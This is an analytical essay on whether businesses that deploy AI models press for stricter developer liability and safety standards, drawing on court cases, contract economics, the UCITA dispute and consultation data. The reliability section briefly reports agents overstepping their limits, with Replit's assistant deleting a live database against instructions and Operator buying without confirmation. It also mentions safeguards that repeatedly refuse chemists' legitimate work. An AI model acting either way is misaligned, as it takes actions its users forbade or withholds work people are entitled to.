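# Do businesses that deploy AI models press for stronger developer liability and safety standards?

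## Developers, deployers and what one can demand of the other

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not train the model they rely on. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose models and sell access to them, and banks, insurers, hospitals, retailers and software firms build services on those models. A developer is a company that trains a model or builds the AI system it sells. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models are also called labs. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else, in its own work or in what it offers customers.

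When a model fails, the deployer is often held responsible for the harm. Deployers therefore seem to have a reason to want more than developers volunteer, such as compensation for failures, test results and promises about how the model will behave. Many deployers also have large budgets and experienced lobbyists. If they used these to press for stricter liability and safety standards, developers would face pressure from their own customers, which is harder to dismiss than pressure from campaigners. Whether deployers do this may well depend on the demand.

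### From the model to the customer

A customer using the assistant on a bank's website sees only a chat window, but three businesses may be behind it. A developer trains the underlying model. A software firm rents access to that model and builds a customer-service product by writing standing instructions (a "system prompt"), connecting the model to account records, and perhaps training it further on sample conversations. The bank buys the product, adds its fee schedules, and decides whether the assistant may only answer questions or may also refund a charge.

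No one in this chain knows all the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not what the bank will do with it. The firm in the middle is often smaller and less technically able than the developer, yet it customises the model for the setting where harm occurs. The bank understands its own use best but may not know about weaknesses that firms further up the chain have found. Some of these gaps exist because suppliers keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons. Others would remain even if suppliers were more open, because a risk can arise from the way two firms' components interact and first appear when the bank's customers use the system.

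Each organisation in an AI supply chain can add its own system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that the others will often be unaware of it. If a bank's assistant begins to treat one group of customers worse than another, the bank cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, its software supplier's, or the combination. A firm sees its contractual partners and little beyond them, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), following earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, calls the "accountability horizon".

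The bank can reword its instructions, narrow the assistant's permissions, send difficult questions to staff, or cancel the contract, but it cannot retrain the developer's model. It also depends on its suppliers to tell it when they replace one version with another. Developers, in turn, depend on deployers to tell them what happens in use. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on their refinements and on actual effects.

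The software firm is a customer of the lab, with complaints of its own, but it is also a developer to the bank and would like to keep its liability small. Many companies that one might count as deployers are in this position, so it is doubtful that deployers as a class want the same thing.

### Who pays when the assistant errs

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a borrower that she can repay her loan early without a charge. She has a contract with the bank but not with the software firm or the developer, so she would ordinarily claim against the bank.

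*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, followed this pattern. A passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation (failing to take reasonable care that statements to a customer are accurate) and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. No separate developer of the chatbot was a party to the case.

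A small-claims ruling carries little weight elsewhere, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar view in 2026. According to *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones.

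Banks answer to regulators as well as customers. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, while taking more account of what developers and integrators contributed to the risk. Microsoft, a large seller of AI services to such firms, funded their research. They report that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had seemed unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but that a 2026 review for the authority left the matter to future reform.

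An American lawsuit could shift some liability from businesses that deploy AI to the vendors that supply it. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through screening software made by Workday, and employers rejected him every time. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He argues that a vendor to which employers delegate part of their hiring is their "agent", and that federal discrimination law applies directly to agents (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed in July 2024. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the amended claims (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the proposed class action and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim;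 a hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer switches on and configures the features. If that defence succeeds, the employers that buy such software are the obvious targets left. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, warns employers that they are likely to remain targets whatever happens to vendors. Chang rests the agency theory partly on the powers that customers keep, such as disabling a feature, auditing the outputs or overriding a rejection. An employer with those powers will find it hard to argue that the vendor alone was in charge.

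European law already reaches further up the AI supply chain. The EU AI Act assigns duties to companies along the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components.

### Recovering the loss

Once the bank has compensated its borrowers, it will want to recover some of the money from its suppliers, and how much it can recover depends partly on the contract. Suppose thousands of people got the wrong answer about early repayment, the bank owes them $1 million, and it pays the software firm $200,000 a year.

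A warranty is a contractual promise that a product meets a stated standard, with a remedy if it does not. The software firm might warrant that the assistant quotes the bank's fee schedule correctly in 99 of 100 test questions; a product sold "as is" has no such warranty. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims. According to a Singapore roundtable recorded in Norhashim's *Responsibility for AI*, some developers already offer one for intellectual-property claims. That would not help the bank here, because the borrowers' complaint is not about copyright. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees for a set period. With a cap at one year's fees, the bank recovers at most $200,000 and bears the other $800,000. The cap does not reduce what the borrowers can claim from the bank, because they never signed that contract.

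Legislatures and courts also set rules for harm that several parties caused together. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the bank, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the borrowers may collect the whole $1 million from any one of the three, which must then pursue the others for their shares. Under fault allocation, each pays only its own share, so the bank owes $500,000. The choice of rule matters most when one of them cannot pay. If the software firm is bankrupt, the bank and the developer must cover its $300,000 under joint and several liability, while the borrowers bear that loss under fault allocation.

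A bank that deploys AI and a large developer are both easy to find and able to pay, so both have good reason to prefer that liability be divided according to fault. On this point their interests may well align against those of the people harmed. A deployer's complaint that it carries too much liability is therefore weak evidence that it wants the law to be harder on developers overall.

### Money, tests and guarantees

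A demand that developers pay for harm does not change the model unless the prospect of paying leads them to improve it. In the example above, a bank that got its cap raised from $200,000 to $1 million would be fully covered and might take no further interest in why the assistant was wrong.

A deployer can also ask the developer, or an outside evaluator, to test the model and share the results, for instance in a model card, a standard description of how a model was built and tested, its intended use and its known limits. Regulated deployers may be reluctant to ask, even though one would expect any buyer to want the results. Reed and colleagues point out that a regulated firm that monitors its AI closely generates evidence that a regulator can later use against it, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The same logic applies to information from suppliers, since a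 bank that has read about a failure in the model card cannot later say that the failure surprised it.

The hardest thing for a deployer to get from a developer is a behavioural guarantee, a binding promise about what the model will or will not do, rather than about uptime or data handling. An example is "The assistant will never move money without the customer's confirmation." Such promises are truly difficult for developers to make because a generative model's response to a given input is unpredictable and may not recur. Developers could still offer to pay whenever the promise is broken, but then the deployer's demand for a guarantee becomes a demand for money.

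### Reliability and alignment

Deployers mostly talk about reliability, meaning how consistently a system does the task they bought it for, at the stated accuracy and without unannounced changes. AI safety researchers worry more about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it acts on its own or nobody is watching. A bank's demand for reliability may or may not help with alignment.

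Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the reliability of agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing files or making purchases. They test whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can predict when it is likely to fail, and limits the damage when it does. To measure consistency, they run each task several times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Constant failure gets full marks because it is predictable, so a bank can avoid using its assistant for a task it always gets wrong. Testing 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

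Their safety score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the breaches are on average. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, always at the worst severity, still scores 0.99. They therefore keep safety out of the overall average and treat it as a separate constraint. A bank drafting a guarantee would be wise to do the same.

Rabanser and colleagues treat alignment with human values as outside their subject, but two of their opening examples concern alignment as well as reliability. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases, the agent did something its user did not intend. A bank would object for purely commercial reasons if its assistant started issuing refunds when it had permission only to answer questions,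 and a developer that fixed the fault would have made some progress on alignment.

Other hazards give the buyer no such reason to object. Suppose the model behind the bank's assistant could also give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. The bank's customers ask about overdrafts, so the capability never shows and the bank loses nothing. The bank therefore has reason to test the model only under the conditions of its intended deployment. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, told NTIA that such testing is not enough to check for dangerous behaviour.

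The boundary between developers' and deployers' responsibility shifts with the hazard. A model that is good at breaking into computers threatens banks whether or not they have bought it. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a RAND panel whose participants thought that lawsuits over data breaches could move from the company that suffered the breach to the developer whose system the attackers misused. Banks would have a stake in that change as potential victims of an attack, but their contracts for customer-service assistants would not secure it.

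### What would count as a constituency

Deployers would form a political constituency for stricter standards if their interests largely coincided and an organisation representing them pressed for more than developers already accept.

There is some reason to doubt the first condition. Norhashim reports that some deployers value stability and transparency and favour regulation, while others prefer rapid, unimpeded development. Companies usually organise through a trade association, which lobbies and sets common positions for its industry. If a bank uses its buying power to quietly negotiate a better contract for itself, its competitors and the public gain nothing unless the better terms spread to other contracts.

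The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A deployer that asks for copyright indemnities does not meet it, because some developers already sell them. Opposing rules that burden deployers is not enough either. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, advised NTIA that regulators should concentrate on the operators of algorithms rather than on developers. Deployers have good reason to oppose such a rule, and could defeat it without asking any developer to make a safer model. A deployer might also meet the test for one demand and fail it for another. For example, it might insist that developers pay for wrong answers about loans but show no interest in tests for dangerous capabilities.

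## Why business customers might organise, or might not: theory and an earlier software dispute

If deployers cared about wrong answers but not about dangerous capabilities, that would largely fit economic theory. In theory, they have good reason to want developers to bear more of the cost of failures, but also several reasons to leave the campaigning to others. One test of this is an American dispute from 1999 to 2003, in which insurers, manufacturers, retailers and libraries fought a model law that the software industry wanted, and they largely won.

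### Why deployers might push

Suppose a developer updates its model and the new version misreads dates in the European order, so assistants at a thousand companies start quoting wrong deadlines. Each company could build a filter to catch the error for $3,000 each, or $3 million in all, while the developer could correct the model once for $100,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost, which here is the developer. If the companies bear the losses instead, the developer has little reason to spend the $100,000 unless it fears losing their business.

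The companies may also not know about the fault until their customers complain. Participants in the Singapore roundtable that Norhashim recorded asked whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A component maker's design choices shape the finished product, and it may be the only party that knows the component's flaws, which strengthens the case for holding it liable. The participants also thought developers are often best placed to make changes when a failure is systemic.

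Under Calabresi's test, liability can also fall on the deployer. A bank that gave its assistant last year's fee schedule can correct the mistake at almost no cost, and no developer could have caught it. If deployers use this argument, developers will probably use it against them for faults in prompts, data and permissions.

Some deployers already act on their grievance. Norhashim reports that banks have begun to negotiate specific terms with developers. A bank that does this keeps the whole benefit, whereas if it lobbied for a better law it would share the benefit with every competitor.

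### The arithmetic of a campaign

The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on that difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each of them benefits whether or not they contributed. A few parties with a lot at stake organise more easily than many parties with little at stake.

In a hypothetical market, 1,000 deployers each expect to lose $20,000 a year to model faults, or $20 million in total. A proposed law would shift these losses to five developers, at $4 million a year each. A lobbying campaign costs $200,000. A single developer could fund a campaign against the law and save twenty times the cost in the first year. A single deployer that funded a campaign for the law would need ten years to recover the cost from its $20,000 annual saving, while the other 999 would save the same amount without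 paying. If the deployers split the cost evenly, each would pay only $200, but each would do better still if the others paid.

Deployers gain less from stronger liability if developers raise prices in response. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when parties can bargain without cost, the rule about who pays for a harm does not affect how much harm occurs, because they can pay each other to reach the cheapest arrangement. Developers and deployers already trade at a price that can adjust to a new rule. If developers add $18,000 a year to each customer's price, a deployer's annual gain falls from $20,000 to $2,000, and a deployer campaigning alone would need a hundred years to recover its spending.

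That remaining $2,000 could come from developers or from a reduction in losses. Developers that prevent no faults would pay $20 million in claims, collect $18 million through higher prices, and bear the other $2 million, or $400,000 each. This is still enough to justify a $200,000 campaign against the law. But if liability leads them to spend $3 million on testing, and the losses from faults fall to $15 million, their total cost is $18 million. Their customers cover all of it, and the $2 million gain is a real saving that leaves developers no worse off. Developers that expected this outcome would have little reason to resist. If they resist anyway, they probably doubt that they can pass the cost on, or they fear rare and very large judgments that are hard to build into a price.

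Not all deployers would gain, either. Suppose half of them test carefully and expect to lose $10,000 a year, while the other half are careless and expect to lose $30,000. If developers covered these losses and charged every deployer $18,000 more a year, the careful ones would be $8,000 worse off and the careless ones $12,000 better off. The careful companies, which probably also have good lobbyists, might then side with the developers.

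The example is too pessimistic in some respects. An expected loss of $20,000 might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million, which a small software firm would happily pay $18,000 to avoid. Deployers also differ in size, and a bank with a hundred times the average exposure would have $2 million a year at stake. If its prices rose by $1.8 million, it would still gain $200,000 and recover the cost of the campaign in a year. Many companies already pay trade association dues for other reasons, such as training and conferences, so the staff who would run a campaign are often in place.

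### Lawsuits, suppliers and double roles

A statute that makes it easier for an injured person to sue over an AI system may well expose a deployer that deals with the public, as well as the developer. Businesses worried about this in Colorado's dispute over how to share liability. Companies had faced a similar problem with the year-2000 date fault in older computer systems. A 1999 federal law set rules for proportionate liability among defendants. It also limited claims against "bystanders", companies that had not made or supplied the faulty equipment, according to FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*. A manufacturer with faulty software might want to sue its supplier, but it could also be sued itself, and a general limit on lawsuits would then protect it.

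Deployers also depend on few suppliers. Training a leading model is expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, but expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. A bank that only needs a model to answer questions about overdrafts therefore has more choice than a software firm that needs the best coding model available.

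This dependence could make customers either less or more likely to press for stronger rules. A customer may not want to antagonise a supplier it cannot replace, and Norhashim's participants worried about "take it or leave it" terms where developers are few and differ little in how responsibly they work. But a customer that cannot threaten to leave also has more to gain from a law. Vipra and Korinek likewise argued that, because market discipline is weak, regulators should hold the most capable models to quality standards, including safety and reliability. They also warned that developers could extend their market power into their customers' businesses, which might lead some deployers to oppose them, though more likely over competition than over safety.

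Some companies that sell software to other businesses have also invested in AI labs. Vipra and Korinek noted that Salesforce and Zoom had both invested in Anthropic by mid-2023. Such a firm may complain about a model's price and reliability and still lose money if the law becomes much harsher on developers. When it serves on a trade association committee with a bank, the two may find it easiest to agree on a position that does little harm to either.

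### What buyers would ask for, and what they would ignore

A rough inequality sorts the possible demands. Let *b* be what a safety measure saves a deployer each year, *p* what the measure costs it in higher prices or lost usefulness, and *k* its share of the cost of campaigning. The deployer comes out ahead if

*b* > *p* + *k*.

*b* does not include the benefit to everyone else. The law can add some of that benefit by making the deployer pay for harm to others, which is why a bank counts its borrowers' losses. But it would be very hard to hold a bank responsible for an attack that a stranger planned using the same model through a different service.

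| Demand | Who mainly benefits | What to expect from deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the buyer's own tasks | The buyer | Strong support |
| Stable versions, with notice of changes | The buyer | Strong support |
| Agents that stay within their permissions | The buyer and its customers | Strong support |
| Disclosure of known faults | The buyer, which may then have to act on them | Support, with some reluctance |
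| Limits on help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly outsiders | Little interest, unless the limits get in the way |
| Safety tests of models that a developer uses only internally | Outsiders | Almost none |
| Slower releases while safety research catches up | Outsiders | Opposition from those waiting for the new model |

For some of these demands, *p* matters more than *b*. If a weapons safeguard makes a model repeatedly refuse requests from a pharmaceutical company's chemists, it disrupts their work every day and gives the company no benefit it can measure. We should expect such a company to ask for looser limits, or at least for an exemption.

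A developer can meet a business customer's demand for limits on a model's permissions without changing the model, even though permissions seem to be where commercial and public interests overlap most. To stop a bank's assistant from issuing refunds, for example, the developer can add ordinary software that rejects every refund request before it reaches the payment system. This protects the bank but leaves the model as likely as before to try to exceed its instructions. How much alignment the public gets from a deployer's demand therefore depends on whether the developer finds it cheaper to retrain the model or to restrict it with separate software.

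Buyers have even less reason to press for protection against alignment failures that appear only in rare or extreme circumstances. A company that has used a model for a year without incident has no commercial reason to pay for research into how it would behave with far more power. The company would suffer along with everyone else in a catastrophe, and it might lose an important service if a government shut the model down. But its share of the benefit from preventing these harms is tiny compared with the public's, so Olson's problem returns on a larger scale. Insurers may be a partial exception. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that a single model used throughout the economy creates systemic risk, and an insurer that covers many of its users could face their claims all at once.

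### The law that software sellers wanted

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a proposed contract law for software, databases and other digital information. It was drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which writes model laws and promotes them to state legislatures. The conference's members are lawyers, judges and law professors appointed by the states. They first planned UCITA as an addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, the main source of American contract law. The American Law Institute, the conference's partner on the code, withdrew in 1999 with doubts about the draft's substance and clarity. The conference approved the text without the institute that July.

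Under the text, as it appears in a bill of the Washington State Legislature (2001), a merchant that licensed a program warranted that it was fit for ordinary use. If the seller knew that the customer was relying on its judgement, it also warranted that the program suited the customer's particular purpose and that any set of components it chose would work together. But the words "as is" would normally cancel all of these warranties. The contract could also limit the customer's remedy to a refund and exclude consequential damages, which compensate for the further losses that a failure causes. Courts can refuse to enforce "unconscionable" (grossly unfair) terms, but the bill declared that excluding damages for a commercial loss was not unconscionable, which left business customers few grounds to challenge such an exclusion.

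Much of this was not new. *Examining the Impact of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (Kinstlick, 2000) described a case that a construction company, Mortenson, had already lost in Washington's Supreme Court. The publisher knew its software had a defect and did not tell Mortenson. The court still upheld a clause limiting damages to the licence fee, although Mortenson said it had not seen the clause until after installation.

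UCITA would have made outcomes like Mortenson's more certain across the country. It validated "shrink-wrap" licences, whose terms the customer first sees on opening the package, after paying. Jean Braucher, a law professor who followed the drafting, objected that customers could not compare terms they had not seen. She also complained, in *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (2000), that sellers would have no duty to disclose defects they knew about, and that a contract could exclude damages even when the remedy it promised had failed. Business users also feared remote disabling of their software, which UCITA would have allowed in some circumstances if the seller believed that the customer had broken the licence.

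An officer of the Alliance of American Insurers, a trade group, told Insurance Journal (2002) that the act would shift risk to customers while "relieving vendors of their obligation to deliver a working product". A business that deploys AI could make the same complaint about its supplier today.

### Who joined the fight, and when

Kinstlick was a party to the dispute, as vice president for government relations at the insurer Prudential. She listed Boeing, Caterpillar, John Deere, Johnson & Johnson and the pharmacy chain Walgreens among the business users that had raised concerns. Warren's similar list of critics included the National Retail Federation. Linux Today's *UCITA*, an extract from the magazine *Government Technology*, reported that Prudential, Caterpillar and the Principal Financial Group opposed UCITA "as large-scale software consumers", rather than on behalf of their own industries.

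These three companies and the insurer John Hancock joined a coalition called 4CITE, along with groups such as the National Consumer Law Center and the Special Libraries Association, according to Computerworld's *Group attacks planned software licensing law*. The coalition later took the name Americans for Fair Electronic Commerce Transactions (AFFECT) and grew to more than sixty members. Microsoft, AOL and the Business Software Alliance were on the other side, according to the American Library Association's *UCITA 101 & 102*.

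Olson's theory explains the timing rather well. The drafters had adopted the Business Software Alliance's proposal for a separate software law in 1995. Kinstlick wrote in October 2000 that insurers had learned of the act "belatedly" and had become vocal only within the past year. By then Virginia and Maryland had both enacted it, Maryland over the opposition of retailers, insurers and several large manufacturers. According to *New Basics*, Braucher's later paper on the coalition's work, both states enacted it before the opposition had organised effectively.

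Once large users noticed UCITA, they had enough at stake to act. Insurers' early estimates of what it would cost them ran to tens of millions of dollars a year. Kinstlick gave no calculation and had an interest in a large figure, but even a tenth of that would pay for a lot of lobbying. A few companies could also achieve a lot on their own. In Illinois, the bill's sponsor agreed to hold it back for 2000 after representatives of Caterpillar and John Deere raised concerns. John Rudin, the chief information officer of Reynolds Metals, helped to organise major employers in Virginia, who won a delay until July 2001 and a committee to study the law, according to an item in Linux Today.

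Library associations helped to found the coalition, so the businesses did not have to build it alone, and this may have mattered as much as the money. In 2003 the coalition's president was the American Library Association's legislative counsel, and its press contact used the library association's email domain. Librarians cared about lending and copying rather than insurers' software budgets, but by doing some of the organising they made it easier for everyone else to join.

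Several industries sought exemptions from UCITA rather than fight it. Braucher reports that film companies, newspaper and magazine publishers, record companies and telecommunications firms negotiated exemptions while Virginia was considering the act. Maryland's attorney general sought an exemption for consumers but failed. The national drafters then copied the industry exemptions into their own text but left out Maryland's consumer amendments. Kinstlick expected the film and broadcasting industries to say nothing more about UCITA.

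Insurers were offered an exemption too, but it covered their agreements with policyholders. They were worried about the software they bought, so they kept fighting. A better exemption might have drawn away some of the coalition's strongest members without helping the libraries or the public.

### Why the drafters gave up

UCITA could bind businesses in states that had not passed it, because a contract could include a clause applying the law of Virginia or Maryland. An insurer in Iowa might accept such a clause by opening a package of software. Iowa responded in 2000 with a "bomb shelter" law, which made these clauses unenforceable there. North Carolina and West Virginia followed in 2001 and Vermont in 2003. The Alliance of American Insurers said it had worked for the Vermont bill (Insurance Journal, 2003).

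The drafters also failed to win over their own profession. A working group of the American Bar Association found the text "daunting for even knowledgeable lawyers to understand", and the drafters approved thirty-eight amendments in August 2002. The amendments did not satisfy the Society for Information Management (2003), whose members were technology executives from more than 2,200 large corporations. It urged the bar association's delegates to vote no, complaining that sellers could still conceal known defects and hide disabling code in their products, and that negotiating contracts would become far more expensive. The drafters withdrew their request for approval in February 2003, when it looked likely to fail.

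Bills in Nevada and Oklahoma failed the same year. Claims Journal (2003) quoted the American Insurance Association calling the Oklahoma result "a big victory for insurers". On 1 August 2003 the conference announced that it would spend nothing more on promoting UCITA and dismiss the drafting committee. The act remained law in Virginia and Maryland.

The conference's president, K. King Burnett, blamed "intense and incessant politics" from consumer groups, insurance companies, libraries and their allies, who had opposed the act "without the suggestion of concrete alternatives". The American Library Association (2003), in *ALA News Re. NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA*, reported his letter and a reply from Braucher, who said the act had fundamental policy problems. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to business customers, because state attorneys general and Federal Trade Commission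 staff had also objected, and a law that experienced lawyers struggled to read might have failed against a weaker coalition.

Burnett had a point about alternatives, at least for a while. AFFECT did not announce its twelve principles for fair software sales until March 2005 (Copycense, *AFFECT Rolls Out Licensing Principles*, 2005). AFFECT's victory had left the existing law in place, so sellers could still offer software "as is", and *UCITA 101 & 102* acknowledged that courts were already enforcing shrink-wrap terms more often than not.

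### How much of this carries over to AI

Some of the same industries now buy AI and face a similar imbalance, in which the seller writes the terms and knows the faults while the buyer bears most of the loss. Kinstlick observed in 2000 that even very large companies increasingly had little power to negotiate their software licences. Under UCITA, a customer that altered a program's code lost the warranties on the altered copy. A similar clause in an AI contract could leave a bank without protection once it had trained the model further on its own data.

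UCITA was unusually easy to oppose, however. One organisation promoted the same text in state after state, so opponents could reuse in Oklahoma an argument that had worked in Illinois. AI bills differ from each other, and many place duties on deployers, so a bank may support parts of a bill and oppose the rest. Businesses that train models further or sell services built on them also have more to fear from a strict rule on developers than an insurer that only used software did in 2000.

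The business objections to UCITA were also mostly about the customers' own losses from hidden terms, undisclosed defects, higher contracting costs and systems that a supplier could switch off. The buyer benefits when these problems are fixed, so the episode shows that business customers will organise over such problems when large sums are at stake. It gives no reason to expect a similar effort over a model's usefulness to terrorists.

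The largest difference between the two cases is what customers need from legislators. AFFECT could win by persuading a sponsor to hold a bill or a committee not to advance it, and the four laws it welcomed only shielded residents from another state's statute. AI developers have less need for a law like UCITA, because their contracts already limit much of what customers can recover. Deployers that want developers to take on more responsibility would have to persuade a majority to vote for a new duty while developers lobbied against it.

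## Consultation answers: technology companies compared with other businesses

Governments that plan AI rules usually invite comments, and comparing retailers' answers with software makers' is one way to find out whether deployers want developers to have stronger duties. Researchers have mostly treated business as a single group, but *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) separates technology companies from other businesses. It uses answers that the European Commission collected between February and June 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

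### The Commission's questionnaire

The Commission received 1,216 responses. Tallberg and colleagues removed private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents they could not identify, which left 505 organisations. Of these, 201 were companies or business associations: 52 in technology, 61 in services and consulting, 22 in manufacturing, 14 in retail and consumer goods, and 52 in other sectors.

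Respondents rated the importance of each item from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), and Tallberg and colleagues averaged the ratings into two measures. Concern about AI combines six worries: danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, actions that nobody can explain, inaccuracy, and difficulty for injured people in getting compensation. Preferred strictness combines six possible legal requirements: training data quality, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and "clear liability and safety rules".

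| Group | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| NGOs, including consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |
| All businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Technology businesses | 3.62 | 4.06 |
| Other businesses | 4.02 | 4.22 |

Businesses were less concerned than other respondents and wanted milder rules, although their score of 4.18 out of 5 does not indicate opposition. Technology businesses scored 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The gap on strictness was 0.16 points (p = 0.4), which means that if the two groups held identical views, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

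The paper's appendix reverses the two groups, describing technology companies as more worried and stricter. The main text is almost certainly right. Technology companies made up about a quarter of the businesses, so the main text's scores of 4.06 for them and 4.22 for other businesses average 4.18, which matches the figure for all businesses. Swapping the scores would give 4.10 instead.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

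Tallberg and colleagues' data are too imprecise to establish their conclusion that technology companies favour legislation as stringent as other businesses do. The gap in strictness between the two groups has a standard error of 0.20 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.6, where a positive number means that other businesses want stricter rules. The upper end is about as large as the gap between businesses and NGOs. With 168 usable answers, the study could easily have missed a difference that mattered.

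The scale also could not distinguish between companies that rated all six requirements "very important", even if some wanted more than others.

Only one of the six requirements concerned liability. The regression tables imply that businesses gave "clear liability and safety rules" about 4.36, their highest score for any requirement, and human oversight about 4.05, their lowest. Yet of the six worries, businesses were least concerned that injured people would struggle to get compensation, scoring it about 3.55, against 4.52 from NGOs. The word "clear" probably explains much of this contrast. A bank that wants the developer to be liable, a developer that wants the bank to be liable, and an insurer that only wants to know who is liable could all answer 5. The Commission's list had no item on who should be liable, and Tallberg and colleagues do not report how technology companies and other businesses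 differed on the liability requirement.

"Other businesses" are also not the same as deployers. A manufacturer that trains its own inspection system is a developer, and so is a consultancy that builds AI tools for clients. A software firm in the technology group may be a lab's customer. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, few companies built their products on someone else's general-purpose model. A retailer that answered the Commission was probably thinking of a system made for one task, perhaps by its own staff.

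The respondents also selected themselves, so Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about generalising. A company with no AI project and no lobbyist in Brussels had little reason to fill in the form. The non-technology companies that did respond were not necessarily wary of AI. The aerospace company Thales, for example, complained that the consultation put its emphasis "more on concerns than on opportunities".

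Another result suggests that greater concern does not always come with demands for stricter regulation. Tallberg and colleagues scored each country on the strength of its commercial AI sector, using start-ups, investment and similar indicators. With the appendix labels corrected, technology companies were less concerned in countries with stronger sectors, while the concern of other businesses hardly changed. The two groups showed no such divergence in how strict they wanted regulation to be. In countries with strong AI sectors, other businesses were therefore noticeably more concerned than technology companies but did not clearly ask for tougher law.

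### What American commenters said about liability

Some American commenters directly addressed who should pay, which the Commission's numbers cannot show. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, a chapter of the agency's March 2024 report on AI accountability, quotes their views without counting them. Anthropic warned that holding developers "solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI". Google DeepMind wanted policymakers to clarify the liability of everyone from researchers to end users when someone misuses a system.

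Salesforce, which sells AI tools to other businesses, described itself as a developer of general, low-risk products. It argued that customers decide how to use these products, and that only customers know what the affected people have been told and what harm could follow. Salesforce was trying to keep responsibility with its customers, as one would expect of a firm in the middle of the supply chain.

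The requests for developers to share responsibility came from advocacy groups. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted laws that make labs, AI providers and the companies using AI jointly culpable. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, said that liability rules should account for how developers of foundation models and the firms that implement those models contribute to remedies. None of the eight commenters NTIA quotes on dividing responsibility is a bank, hospital, insurer or retailer.

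Businesses that use AI raise different complaints elsewhere in the chapter. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, pointed out that the law already regulates technology in employment extensively, and it asked for consistency between federal and state efforts. The Association for Intelligent Information Management reported that insurers had software for years that could analyse crash images to help determine fault, but were afraid to use it because of the potential liability.

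A law that made the developer pay for the software's mistakes would address that fear, but so would a limit on the damages motorists could claim from anyone. NTIA considered the choice largely outside the scope of its report and left it to courts, agencies and legislatures.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

A much larger set of comments followed in 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, said the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. A company that wanted stricter duties for its suppliers would have had to propose them in a consultation aimed partly at avoiding excessive regulation.

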